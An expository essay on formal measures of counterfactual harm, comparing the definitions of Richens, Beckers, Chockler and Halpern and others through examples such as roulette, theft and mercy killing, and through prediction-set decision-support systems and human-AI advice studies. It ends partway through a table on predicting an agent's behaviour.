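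The longer list also removes the tuberculosis cycle, in a sense, because "strong antibiotics when the alternative is no treatment" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative is weak ones" are now separate items. In the population of four groups, each option the hospital chooses scores 2/3 and each option it rejects scores 1/3, so the six items have a consistent ranking.

The hospital still can't tell from this which drug to buy. Koch and colleagues recommend making that choice by scoring all three options together, with a utility that depends on all three of a patient's potential outcomes. For example, an option could earn a point for each of the other two that it beats. In the population of four groups, every option then averages one point, so the three options tie instead of forming a cycle.

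Scoring the drugs together always prevents cycles, but the choice between two drugs may depend on a third, even one the hospital can't obtain. Koch and colleagues show that if the hospital compares drugs only in pairs and treats both drugs in each pair alike, it can be sure of avoiding cycles only by ranking the drugs by average utility.

### The same numbers in a bail hearing

Koch and colleagues also argue that the roulette verdict seems reasonable for bail decisions. A judge can release an arrested person or demand cash bail, which may lead to detention before trial. With the same probabilities as the guns, 83% of people would avoid rearrest if released, and 86% would avoid it under cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of people and causes the rearrest of 12%. A judge who thinks it is worse for the state to harm someone by coercion than to fail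 to prevent a crime could reasonably release everyone.

But bail, unlike the seven-chamber gun, is also a burden in itself. A judge who ignored counterfactuals and treated bail as a fixed burden, worse than 1/42 of a rearrest, would release everyone too. If bail prevented a few rearrests and caused none, the judge who penalises harm would demand it, while the judge who counts a fixed burden would still release everyone. The example is persuasive, but perhaps because bail is a burden rather than because of the 12%.

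Koch and colleagues conclude that a utility can suit one decision and be absurd for another, and that it isn't a statistician's job to tell people which to use. That doesn't explain why the harm penalty is absurd for the guns. The axioms don't explain it either, because they allow almost any utility, including one that rewards causing harm. They also allow the player to care whether the computer makes one draw or two, but provide no reason to care. Gelman and Mikhaeil at least offer a reason for treating the guns differently, which is that the outcome depends on the spin and not on the player.

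### More than one way to average

Koch and colleagues also object that Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is not unique. Let y₀ be 1 if the player would live with the six-chamber gun and 0 otherwise, and let y₁ be the same for the seven-chamber gun. We can write the original score for switching in at least two ways:

- 0.5 if y₁ is greater than y₀, −1 if it is smaller, and 0 if they are equal
- 0.5 × (1 − y₀) × y₁ − y₀ × (1 − y₁)

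These two formulas always agree when y₀ and y₁ are 0 or 1. If we put in the chances 5/6 and 6/7, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives −1/21, so the choice of gun depends on which formula we use. Gelman and Mikhaeil use a third version, which multiplies the size of the gain by 0.5 to get 1/84.

The second version is a weak alternative because it multiplies the two chances, which again assumes independent outcomes, the assumption the remedy was meant to avoid. The other two pose more of a problem because they agree about the guns but disagree about the headache drug, which raises the chances of half of patients by 30 percentage points and lowers those of the other half by 10. The first version ignores the sizes of these changes and gives 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the doctor keeps the old drug. Gelman and Mikhaeil's version gives 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.025, so the doctor switches. Anyone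 who uses the remedy therefore has to decide whether the size of a change in someone's chances matters.

Another objection is that the remedy can break the independence axiom on the longer list. Suppose everyone in one population would live only with the seven-chamber gun, and everyone in another only with the six-chamber gun. Under the first version of the score, as Koch and colleagues divide it between the two choices, taking the seven-chamber gun is worth 0.5 in the first population and 0 in the second. If we replace 40% of the second population with people from the first, the average chances of survival are 60% with six chambers and 40% with seven. Taking the seven-chamber gun is still worth 0, although the axiom requires the replacement to increase that value.

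This example depends on how one writes the score. Gelman and Mikhaeil's own score for switching rises from −1 to −0.2 after the replacement, as it should.

Koch and colleagues prove that when there are only two options and mild conditions hold, the remedy always leads to the same choice as some standard utility. Gelman and Mikhaeil want this result in the gun example. But it means the remedy no longer penalises harm within any group of people who have the same chances.

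### When causes do not fix their effects

The remedy makes outcomes chancy and then averages them before comparing them. Only the averaging changes the verdict on the guns, as another account of chancy outcomes shows.

Pearl's structural causal models assume that background factors fix every outcome. Dawid objects that such factors may not exist, in which case counterfactuals have no meaning. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) looks for a compromise, and agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't invent hidden factors just to make a model deterministic. Even if the world is deterministic in its finest detail, a model in everyday terms may not be. For example, a model of a pool table might record only whether the cue ball hit the others, which doesn't settle where they went.

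Beckers thinks counterfactuals still have meaning in such a model, provided it includes every real cause of the outcome. Any remaining variation is pure chance, so the outcome that occurred is no evidence of what another action would have produced. If the seven-chamber gun kills a player, the chance that the player would have lived with the other gun is 5/6. The harm of switching is 1/7 × 5/6 = 5/42, the same as before.

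A practical advantage of this account is that trial results determine the harm exactly when all the causes are known, because the joint distribution then follows from the marginal ones. But researchers rarely know every cause of a patient's recovery. Beckers expects the account to be most useful for systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

It also has the odd result that harm is almost always positive, even if a treatment raises everyone's chance of recovery (Watson and Beckers, 2026, *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*). Suppose half of patients recover by chance, and a pill has no effect. The pill still has a harm of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because a quarter of patients fail to recover with it and would have recovered without it. Similarly, exchanging a six-chamber gun for an identical one has a harm of 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36,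 which is more than the harm of switching to the safer gun.

Watson and Beckers conclude that a weight on harm chosen for fixed outcomes is too strict for outcomes that depend on chance. They suggest using the harm of an ineffective treatment as a reference point when choosing a lower weight. This would help, but it doesn't solve the roulette problem, because with any weight above zero the player will still refuse some safer gun. A player who can exchange a gun with *n* chambers for one with *n* + 1 will refuse if the weight is above 1/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.001 for guns with 1,000 and 1,001 chambers.

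Chancy models also let Watson and Beckers replace the assumption that a treatment never hurts anyone with a weaker one, that it never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. They apply this to the trial in which 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% without it, and add invented data on what people choose for themselves. In these data, 28% take the drug and recover, 42% take it and don't recover, 14% avoid it and recover, and 16% avoid it and don't recover. A doctor who gives harm a weight of 2 will treat if the harm is below 14%, half the average treatment effect.

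| Evidence and assumptions | Possible harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial alone** | 0–21% | Undecided |
| **Trial and free choices** | 0–16% | Undecided |
| **Both, and the drug never lowers anyone's chance** | 0–11.5% | Treat |
| **Both, and the drug never makes anyone's outcome worse** | 0% | Treat |

The data can't show whether outcomes are fixed or depend on chance. Watson and Beckers prove that models with fixed outcomes and models with chance outcomes can produce the same joint distributions. The snakebite and roulette cases would give identical trial results, so doctors would need to know how the antidotes work to tell them apart.

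This also affects treatments 1 and 2. In the original example, being robust, resistant or allergic is a fixed trait of each patient. Suppose instead that every patient has a 50% chance of surviving untreated and an 80% chance with either treatment, and no trait determines who survives.

| | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed traits** | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Pure chance, averaging first (Gelman and Mikhaeil)** | 0 | 0 |
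| **Pure chance, independent outcomes (Beckers)** | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If survival is pure chance, neither approach distinguishes the treatments. But Beckers's approach can if the model includes more detail about how patients die. Suppose it includes, as a separate chance event, whether the patient's body fights off the disease. Neither treatment affects this event, so we hold it fixed when we ask what would have happened without treatment. A patient who died on treatment 1 had failed to fight off the disease and would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. A patient who died of a reaction to treatment 2 might have fought off the disease, with a probability of one half, so the harm is again 0.1.

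## The second robber: where the counterfactual comparison misses harm

The roulette and tuberculosis cases suggest that counterfactual harm is a poor guide to choosing. In other cases, the comparison may not identify the right harms. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. If the default action is "don't rob Bob", Bob ends up without clubs either way, so by this measure Alice has deprived him of only a moment's use of them. Eve hasn't harmed him either, because she never touched the clubs. Under the comparison, then, nobody did Bob any real harm, even though his clubs were stolen.

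Philosophers call this preemption. Ben Bradley illustrated it in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) with a story about Batman, who dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Bradley also described the opposite error. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the comparison counts the decision as a harm, although most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

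Richens and colleagues answer that a question about harm must specify which action to compare with and, in some cases, which of its effects to include.

### Choosing the default action

Suppose Alice owns some golf clubs that Bob would love to have, and she keeps them. She has no duty to give them away, so the natural default is that she keeps them. Her decision matches the default, so its harm is 0. Now suppose Alice works in a golf shop and refuses to hand over clubs that Bob has already paid for. Here the natural default is that she hands them over. If having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them is worth 0, her refusal does a harm of 1. In both cases Bob ends up without clubs because Alice didn't give him any, so the difference in harm comes only from the default.

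The default can differ from what the person ought to have done. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines by giving treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the default is the guideline treatment, the harm is 0, because that is the treatment the doctor gave. Richens and colleagues think that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is comparing it with giving no treatment. With that default, the harm is 0.5.

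Stating a default also helps when the same person would otherwise have done something worse. In a case that Bradley takes from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, a man in a rage chokes a philosopher called Phil. The man would have dismembered Phil if anger-management classes had not taught him some restraint. Choking Phil is therefore a benefit compared with what the man would otherwise have done, but it is a harm if the default is leaving Phil alone.

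Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, proposes that in cases like Phil's we should compare a free act with the nearest situation in which the person doesn't freely perform any act of that type. The person's most basic intention determines the type. The man's basic intention was to hurt Phil, so we compare the choking with a situation in which he doesn't try to hurt Phil. If the man had really lost control, and choking Phil was the only way to stop himself from doing worse, Hanna accepts that the choking was a benefit overall.

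None of this helps with the second robber, because the measure gives a harm of 0 with either default. If the default is not robbing Bob, Eve takes the clubs and Bob still loses them. If the default is robbing him, we are comparing the theft with itself.

### Holding Eve fixed

Richens and colleagues therefore add path-specific harm, which counts only the effects that reach the victim by chosen routes. Let *a* be 1 if Alice robs Bob, *e* be 1 if Eve does, and *b* be 1 if Bob still has his clubs. Two equations describe the story:

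e = 1 − a

b = (1 − a) × (1 − e)

Alice robs Bob and Eve does not, so *a* is 1, *e* is 0 and *b* is 0. To calculate the ordinary harm, called the total harm, we set *a* to 0 and let everything else respond. Eve would then rob Bob, so *b* would still be 0 and the total harm is 0. To calculate the direct harm, we set *a* to 0 but keep *e* at its actual value of 0. Now *b* is 1, and the direct harm is 1 − 0 = 1.

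The general formula is almost the same as the one for ordinary harm:

h_g(a, x, y) = Σ P_g(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The letter *g* stands for the causal links we include. P_g is the probability of each outcome *y′* under the default action, in a model where the default has its effects only through those links. If we leave out a link, the variable it points to responds to what actually happened. Here we leave out the link from Alice to Eve.

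Medical researchers sometimes need this kind of calculation. Richens and colleagues imagine a badly designed trial in which untreated patients receive additional care. Suppose 80% of treated patients and 65% of untreated patients survive, but only 50% of the untreated patients would have survived without the additional care. The treatment raises survival by 15 points if we include its effect on who gets the care, and by 30 points if we don't. Someone who wants to know how well the treatment itself works will need the second figure.

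### A theft and a mercy killing

Holding Eve fixed gives the expected answer about the golf clubs, but we can't always do it. Richens and colleagues show this with two more stories, adapted from a problem philosophers call "preventing worse".

In one example, Bob has $2 in a marketplace. Alice sees that Eve, a better thief, is about to take both dollars, so she takes $1 first. Bob notices and calls the police, so Eve can't rob him. In the other, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to rescue him and has no clear shot at Eve, but she can shoot Bob, who then dies painlessly.

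Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the marketplace, and many would say that she didn't harm him by shooting him. But the same equations describe both stories. Let *s* be 1 if Alice acts, *t* be 1 if Eve then does what she planned, and *y* be Bob's outcome, where 2 is best and 0 is worst:

t = 1 − s

y = s + 2 × (1 − s) × (1 − t)

| | What happened | Alice does nothing, Eve responds | Alice does nothing, Eve held fixed | Total harm | Direct harm |
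|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice steals the clubs** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice steals $1** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice shoots Bob** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Always using total harm would imply that Alice did Bob a favour by stealing his dollar, while always using direct harm would imply that she harmed him with the shot that spared him torture. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft. They use total harm for the shot, since Alice fired because of what Eve would otherwise have done. They add that the shot still does direct harm, so whether Alice harmed Bob depends on which measure is used.

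Alice's reason for firing seems the wrong basis for deciding whether she harmed Bob. If she had shot him out of hatred, knowing nothing of Eve's plans, she would have spared him the same torture. Bob fares the same in both cases, even though her motive changes what we think of her.

A better explanation may be that the equations leave out one of Alice's options. In the marketplace she could have shouted a warning, and Bob would have kept both dollars. With "warn Bob" as the default, the total harm of the theft is $1, and we don't need to hold Eve fixed. No such option exists in the captive's story. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a thief who had no way of warning Bob would still seem to harm him.

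The choice between total and direct harm also matters before anyone acts. If Alice subtracts direct harm with a weight of λ, shooting scores 1 − λ and doing nothing scores 0, so she leaves Bob to be tortured whenever λ is above 1. If she subtracts total harm, she shoots whatever the weight. The shot improves Bob's outcome by 1, but its direct benefit minus its direct harm is 0 − 1 = −1, so the theorem that benefit minus harm equals the gain in utility fails for the direct measures. Total harm therefore seems the right measure for someone deciding what to do about Eve. Direct harm is more useful afterwards, when a court wants to know what the thief took.

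### Harm as falling below a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a different repair. They drop the default action and use a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. They also replace the simple "but for" test of causation with a more elaborate one that Halpern developed. An action, rather than some alternative, causes an outcome, rather than a different outcome, if it meets three conditions:

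- **AC1.** The action and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** Under the alternative, the different outcome would have followed, provided that we hold some set of other facts as they actually were. The set can be empty, in which case this is the "but for" test.
- **AC3.** The action contains no unnecessary part.

An action then harms someone if it meets the first two of the following conditions. If the same alternative also meets the third, the harm is strict:

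- **H1.** The person's utility is below the default utility.
- **H2.** For some alternative, the action caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
- **H3.** With nothing held fixed, the alternative would have left the person at least as well off as they are now.

In the golf clubs example, we can set the default utility to 1, since Bob can expect to keep what he owns. His utility is 0, so H1 holds. If we hold fixed that Eve didn't rob him, he would have kept the clubs had Alice left him alone, so H2 holds. With nothing held fixed, he would have had no clubs, which is no worse than what happened, so H3 holds too.

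| | Default utility | H1 | H2 | H3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice steals the clubs** | 1 (keeps clubs) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict harm |
| **Alice keeps her own clubs** | 0 (no gift) | No | Yes | Yes | No harm |
| **Alice steals $1** | 2 (keeps both dollars) | Yes | Yes | No | Harm, but not strict |
| **Alice shoots Bob** | 2 (survives) | Yes | Yes | No | Harm, but not strict |

The definition handles preemption and the gift without anyone having to choose a path. But it treats the $1 theft and the mercy killing alike unless we lower the default for the captive. If we think a captive in Bob's position can expect only to be tortured to death, H1 fails and Alice did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues say much the same about euthanasia. They think people who disagree about whether it harms the patient really disagree about the default.

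The default utility often depends on custom. An American waiter who receives no tip is worse off than he could expect, but a waiter in a European country without tipping is not. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, also measure the size of a harm, which is

max{0, min(d, U(y′)) − U(y)}

for whichever alternative makes it largest. Here *d* is the default utility, *y* is what happened and *y′* is the better outcome. Suppose a waiter can expect $20 but his customer has only $5 in cash. If the customer leaves $1, the harm is $4, because nothing she could have done would have given him more than $5. If she has $30 and leaves $20, the harm is 0, although she could have left more.

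The list of alternatives can also change the verdict here. In the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2024), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern discuss a self-driving car that swerves into a fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. The driver is hurt, but less badly than he would have been in the collision. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, it harmed him, but not strictly. The driver claims that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and we add alerting him to the list, the harm is strict.

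### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues argue that the definition finds harm where there is none. In their main example, a soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer has a duty to save him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

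The soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so staying on the bank has a counterfactual harm of 0. But under AC2, we can hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. With that fixed, if the officer attempts a rescue, the first sharpshooter can't fire, the second has no reason to, and the soldier lives. The officer's decision therefore caused the death and, if the soldier could expect to live, harmed him. It even counts as strict harm, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had actually attempted a rescue.

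(In the published equations, a soldier whom nobody rescues dies even if nobody shoots him. The second sharpshooter's shot then doesn't count as a cause of death, although Richens and colleagues assume that it harmed him. Adding a variable for drowning solves this problem and leaves the verdict on the officer unchanged.)

Beckers and colleagues reply with a simpler version. Two soldiers are waiting for an order to shoot someone, and one of them is a spy who will do the opposite of what the officer orders. The victim dies whether or not the officer gives the order. Saying that the officer caused the death sounds right if he gives the order but much less plausible if he doesn't, although the causal structure is the same. They set this aside as an unsolved problem about causation in general, which a theory might solve by treating giving an order differently from not giving one.

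This is a fair account of where the difficulty comes from, but the definition still gives the wrong answer about the drowning soldier. Richens and colleagues would get the same wrong answer if they held the first sharpshooter fixed, but they choose not to, on the grounds that this isn't the harm we are asking about. Their method needs someone to make that judgement, while AC2 allows any set of facts that gives a better outcome.

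### What each side says about the other's choices

Beckers and colleagues think this judgement gives the modeller too much freedom. Richens and colleagues can get almost any verdict by choosing a suitable default action and path, and they explain neither choice systematically. For the doctor who followed the guidelines, they get a positive harm only by changing the default from the guideline treatment to no treatment. Beckers and colleagues question the point of having a default if any action can be chosen as one.

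Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline, as in a drug trial, and that choosing one doesn't mean it is harmless. By contrast, the rival definition implies that anyone who reaches the default utility has suffered no harm, which they think is false.

The paper supports this with an example in which a theft is followed by a gift. Bob has $1. Alice runs up a debt of *K* dollars on his credit card, and Eve then gives him *K* dollars, so he ends with $1 again. If the default is $1, H1 fails and Alice's theft does not count as harm. To get a harm of *K*, we would have to say that Bob could expect at least 1 + *K* dollars, a sum that grows with the size of the theft. If we hold Eve's gift fixed, the direct harm is *K*.

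Beckers and colleagues accept that the second robber does no harm. They think Richens and colleagues confuse harm with wrongdoing. A forest fire can harm people without anyone being to blame, so whether something is harmful shouldn't depend on anyone's duties.

The two sides also disagree about a second version of the unreceived gift. Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Richens and colleagues say that Alice still only failed to benefit Bob. Beckers and colleagues say that she harmed him, because he could expect not to be robbed, but that this doesn't make her blameworthy. Their position is consistent, but it means that every neighbour with a spare golf club harmed Bob that day, so the measure is of little use for finding out who harmed him.

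The definitions also differ on treatments 1 and 2. Beckers and colleagues consider all the available options at once and take being cured as the default utility. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients, the same figure as when treatment 2 is the default action, and treatment 2 harms all 20% of the patients it kills. By the same method, leaving everyone untreated harms 46%, because half of untreated patients die and 92% of those would have survived with at least one of the treatments.

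| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Richens and colleagues, default of no treatment** | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Beckers and colleagues, default of being cured** | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.2 |

Treatment 1 is better than treatment 2 in both rows, but the rows differ on doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues object that with no treatment as the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody and should prefer treating nobody to giving treatment 2. That preference follows if the hospital only minimises harm. With harm-penalised utility, it follows only if the weight on harm is above 3. Still, it is odd to assign zero harm to a hospital that lets half its patients die when two effective drugs are available.

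A practical difference is that Beckers and colleagues' definition requires a search through sets of facts to hold fixed, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most real uses to need only a few variables. Richens and colleagues doubt this and point out that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes.

### Abandoning the concept, or defending the comparison

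Bradley thinks the comparative account is the best one available, but that preemption and the unreceived gift defeat it. He concludes that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theory should use better-behaved notions instead. He also rejects the view he finds in Norcross that harm is always relative to whichever alternative the conversation makes salient, because he thinks harm would then lose its moral importance. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) also opposes Norcross, but it defends the standard account, arguing that some acts are harmful in themselves and not just relative to a chosen alternative.

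Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* relies on two distinctions. The first is between better outcomes that were close to happening and those that were not. In one example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. As Hanna explains the argument, Archie changed his mind easily, so he would probably have kept the hat anyway, and his decision made no difference to Jughead. We do call it a harm when the better outcome was about to happen and someone had to step in to stop it.

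Hanna replies that this depends on Archie's reasons. If Archie kept the hat only because a fashion critic sneered at it, he might well have given it to Jughead otherwise, and then the account counts his change of mind as a harm. Hanna accepts this result. If the Joker talks Batman out of giving Robin the golf clubs, the Joker seems to have harmed Robin a little. But he did so only by changing Batman's mind, and Robin's loss is the same whoever we blame for it. So Batman's change of mind harmed Robin a little too.

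Klocksiem also distinguishes harm overall from harm in one respect. He says Batman's heart attack harmed him in one respect but not overall. Hanna agrees, and explains the harm in one respect by treating the heart attack as one of a group of events that together deprived Batman of the rest of his life. In the same way, Alice's theft and Eve's readiness to steal together deprived Bob of his clubs, because he would still have them if Alice had not stolen them and Eve had not been ready to.

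This is more plausible than it first sounds. Bradley himself grants that Batman would have little reason to care whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him. Similarly, Bob would gain nothing by paying a guard to stop Alice unless the guard also stopped Eve. The comparison is right about what Alice's theft alone changed for Bob, but it doesn't show whom he should ask to return his clubs.

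De Villiers-Botha, in a paper also titled *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails and that preemption and the unreceived gift expose the same underlying weakness. Klocksiem (2022) returns to the gift in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* with a new proposal that separates whether there is a harm from whether someone has done it. Robin's lack of clubs can then be a harm that Batman didn't do. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this approach in *Doing Harm*. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes the trouble to judging every act by the same comparison. It argues that a situation raises particular questions about a person's interests, and that only some of the available acts are relevant alternatives for answering them.

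### Whether a factual measure would do better

Before-and-after measures work well in the second robber case. Bob had clubs in the morning and has none in the afternoon, and a security camera would show Alice taking them. Zhou, who defends such a measure, can say that Alice harmed Bob without mentioning what Eve would have done. If every case were like this one, we might not need to compare outcomes with alternatives, except perhaps to determine causation.

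But the same measure can't distinguish a mercy killing from a murder. Suppose Eve had been about to release Bob when Alice shot him. Bob was alive before the shot and dead after it, as in the original story, and everything else that happened could be the same too. On the scale from 0 to 2, the shot now has a total harm of 1, because Bob would have gone free. Any score based on what happened must be the same for both shootings, unless someone has also recorded Eve's intentions and worked out what she would have done.

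Direct harm doesn't depend on what Eve would have done, but it still can't always be determined from the record, as the two patients with the same chart show. A second saboteur was waiting to swap Ruth's pills if the first didn't, and we can suppose that another was waiting to swap Paul's. The real medicine would have raised Ruth's health from 40 to 90 and done nothing for Paul.

| | Health before and after | Total harm of the first swap | Direct harm, second saboteur held fixed |
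|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 40 and 40 | 0 | 50 |
| **Paul** | 40 and 40 | 0 | 0 |

The objection from preemption is correct, because total harm doesn't include what the first saboteur did to Ruth. A before-and-after measure doesn't include it either. Detecting it requires comparing Ruth's health with what her health would have been if both saboteurs had left her pills alone, and her chart doesn't record the latter.

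Beckers and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about default utilities. They considered dropping the comparison in H2 and counting any action that causes an outcome below the default as harmful, but rejected the idea because of cases like Barney's. Barney has a painful disease and takes one pill, which partly cures him. A second pill would have completed the cure, but without the first pill nothing would have helped. Taking the first pill caused a partial cure, which is below the default of full health, but it plainly didn't harm him. We need to know that he would have been worse off without it to see this.

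Giving up the word "harm", as Bradley recommends, wouldn't remove the need for these comparisons. A hospital could report that the first swap left Ruth 50 points worse off than if nobody had touched her pills, and no worse off than if the first saboteur had left them to the second. To make either comparison, the hospital would need to know what the medicine would have done for her.

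## Software that advises people, and agents judged by their record

Suppose a doctor has to name a skin condition from a photograph, and a program shortens the list of possible conditions before she chooses. If the program removes the right one, she will get the answer wrong, even if she would have got it right without help. A program like this can raise doctors' average accuracy and still cause errors they would not have made alone.

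Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, looked for a way to limit these errors. In the systems they study, a classifier (a program that labels images) gives each possible label a score. The system lists the top label and any others that score above a cut-off. The person has to choose from this list, so they don't have to learn when to trust the software. With the strictest cut-off the list has one label, and with the loosest it has all of them, so the person in effect decides alone.

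### Right alone, wrong with help

The default action here is to let people decide alone, and the utility is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Harm is the share of decisions that people would get right alone but wrong with the system. Richens and colleagues would start with what someone did using the system and ask what that person would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues start with what someone did alone and ask what that person would have done using the system. Both approaches give the same average harm, but the second lets researchers study the harm before anyone uses the system.

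In the following example, people working alone are right 77% of the time, about the rate for the hardest images that Straitouri and colleagues analysed. The other figures are invented.

| | List contains the right label | System removes the right label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| **Wrong alone** | 17 | 6 | 23 |

Researchers only need to collect unaided answers and run the program on the same images to fill in this table. The system certainly does harm in the 5 cases at the top right, because nobody can choose a label that isn't on the list. It may also do harm in the 72 cases next to them, because someone who would have found the right label among all 16 might miss it on a shorter list.

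Straitouri and colleagues consider two assumptions about lists that contain the right label:

- **Counterfactual monotonicity.** If a person would choose the right label from a longer list, they would also choose it after the system removes some of the wrong ones. The harm is then exactly 5%.
- **Interventional monotonicity.** For each image, removing wrong labels never lowers the share of people who choose the right one. The harm is then between 5% and 22%.

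The 22% is a worst case. When the list contains the right label, people make 17 errors alone, so by the second assumption they make at most 17 with the system. All 17 could come from people who would have been right alone, which would add 17 cases of harm to the 5 that are certain.

No experiment can confirm the first assumption, because it compares two choices by the same person in the same situation. Researchers can test the second by giving different lists to different groups, but the upper limit on harm that it provides is very loose. A system that removes no labels does no harm, yet the upper limit in that case is 23%, the share of people who are wrong when they choose alone.

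A trial of the system would help more. Suppose it finds that accuracy rises to 82%. The list contains the right label in 89 cases, so people still get 7 of those wrong, and the harm is between 5% and 12%. This calculation requires neither assumption.

### Keeping the harm under a limit

Straitouri and colleagues adapt a statistical method called conformal risk control to choose the cut-off. Under the first assumption, it works as follows:

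1. Collect people's unaided answers to a sample of images whose right labels are known.
2. For a given cut-off, count the right answers that the system would have removed from the list.
3. Add one to this count, and divide by the number of answers plus one.
4. Accept the cut-off if the result is no higher than the chosen limit on harm.

With a limit of 1%, the count can be at most 9 for 999 answers and must be zero for 99. Adding one allows for possible harm to the next person. If the next case comes from the same population as the sample, its expected harm is within the limit. But the limit applies to the average, so most of the harm could still fall on one group, as Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge.

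Under the second assumption, the method also has to limit the cases in which people would be wrong on their own and the list contains the right label. To guarantee a harm of at most 5% in the example, the system would perversely have to remove the right label from the list in at least 18 of the 23 cases that people get wrong on their own, so it would have no chance of helping in those cases.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. One dataset has 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people. In the other, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers using the lists that one classifier could produce. Every system that removed any labels did some harm. The cut-offs that the method accepted usually kept harm within the limit, but it also rejected many that would have been safe. With a limit of 1%, the most accurate systems did too much harm to qualify. This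 conflict between accuracy and harm appeared with all five classifiers tested on the first dataset, and also in the second dataset.

These results rely on the first assumption, so they count only the cases in which the system removed the correct label. They also come from one set of images and count every error equally, although a hospital would care much more about a missed cancer than about a mix-up between two harmless rashes.

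Someone who cares only about accuracy could reasonably choose the most accurate system and accept the harm. But they would still want to know how large the harm is, just as a hospital would want a test for a drug allergy. If the system in the example could recognise when it was about to remove the right label, and show the full list instead, accuracy would rise by 5 points.

### Asking the same person twice

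Some newer studies record each person's answer before and after they see advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made 50 predictions with advice from several AI systems and could change their first answer each time. One of its measures is how often people kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. In the rest of those cases, they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) compared two versions of an AI in a crowdsourcing task, one with a target rate of 5% for counterfactual harm and the other with a target of 30%. People lost the right answer less often with the 5% target. This suggests that developers can influence how often people go wrong without modeling how much each person trusts the AI.

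With two answers from each person, researchers can count the inner cells that a trial with separate groups leaves unknown, but they can lose this information again by averaging. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) subtracts people's initial accuracy from their final accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose people start with 60 right answers out of 100 and finish with 50. They may have lost 10 and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 15. The paper recommends also reporting the share of right answers that people kept, which is 83% in the first case and 58% in the second.

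Even then, the person might not have kept her first answer without advice. Suppose she starts with a wrong answer and would have noticed the mistake on a second look, but the AI agrees with her and she stops checking. Both her answers are wrong, so the study records no harm. This is the same problem as with Ruth, whose health stayed at 40 because someone swapped the medicine that would have cured her. The study can also record harm that the advice didn't cause, since some people would have abandoned a right answer anyway. A control group that answers twice without advice could show how common these changes are, but not which of the advised people would have made them.

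Asking for a first answer may also change how people respond to advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which analyses ten datasets, reports that people are unlikely to change their minds when the AI disagrees with them, even if it is right. Someone who sees the advice before forming an opinion might follow it more readily, whether it is right or wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases across the ten datasets, and the gains from right advice outweighed the losses from wrong advice, but this is a net result, like an average treatment effect.

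### Predicting what an agent will do

Some AI systems act by themselves instead of advising a person. Their developers can watch what they do in familiar conditions, but also need to know what they will do when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much the first can reveal about the second. They make three main assumptions:

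- The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model.
- In familiar conditions, this internal model correctly predicts the results of each action.
- The observer has unlimited data on those results, including the agent's utility.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two drugs, M and N. Its patients fall into five equally common types, which the AI and the observer can tell apart only by blood pressure. The AI may later have to treat patients who also take another medicine, which gives them all normal blood pressure. Two causal models fit the original data perfectly but give different predictions of what happens then.

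| Type of patient | Original blood pressure | Recovers in familiar conditions | Recovers with the other medicine, model 1 | Recovers with the other medicine, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Normal | On N only | On N only | On N only |
| **2** | High | On N only | On neither | On M only |
| **3** | High | On M only | On N only | On M only |
| **4** | Normal | On both | On both | On both |
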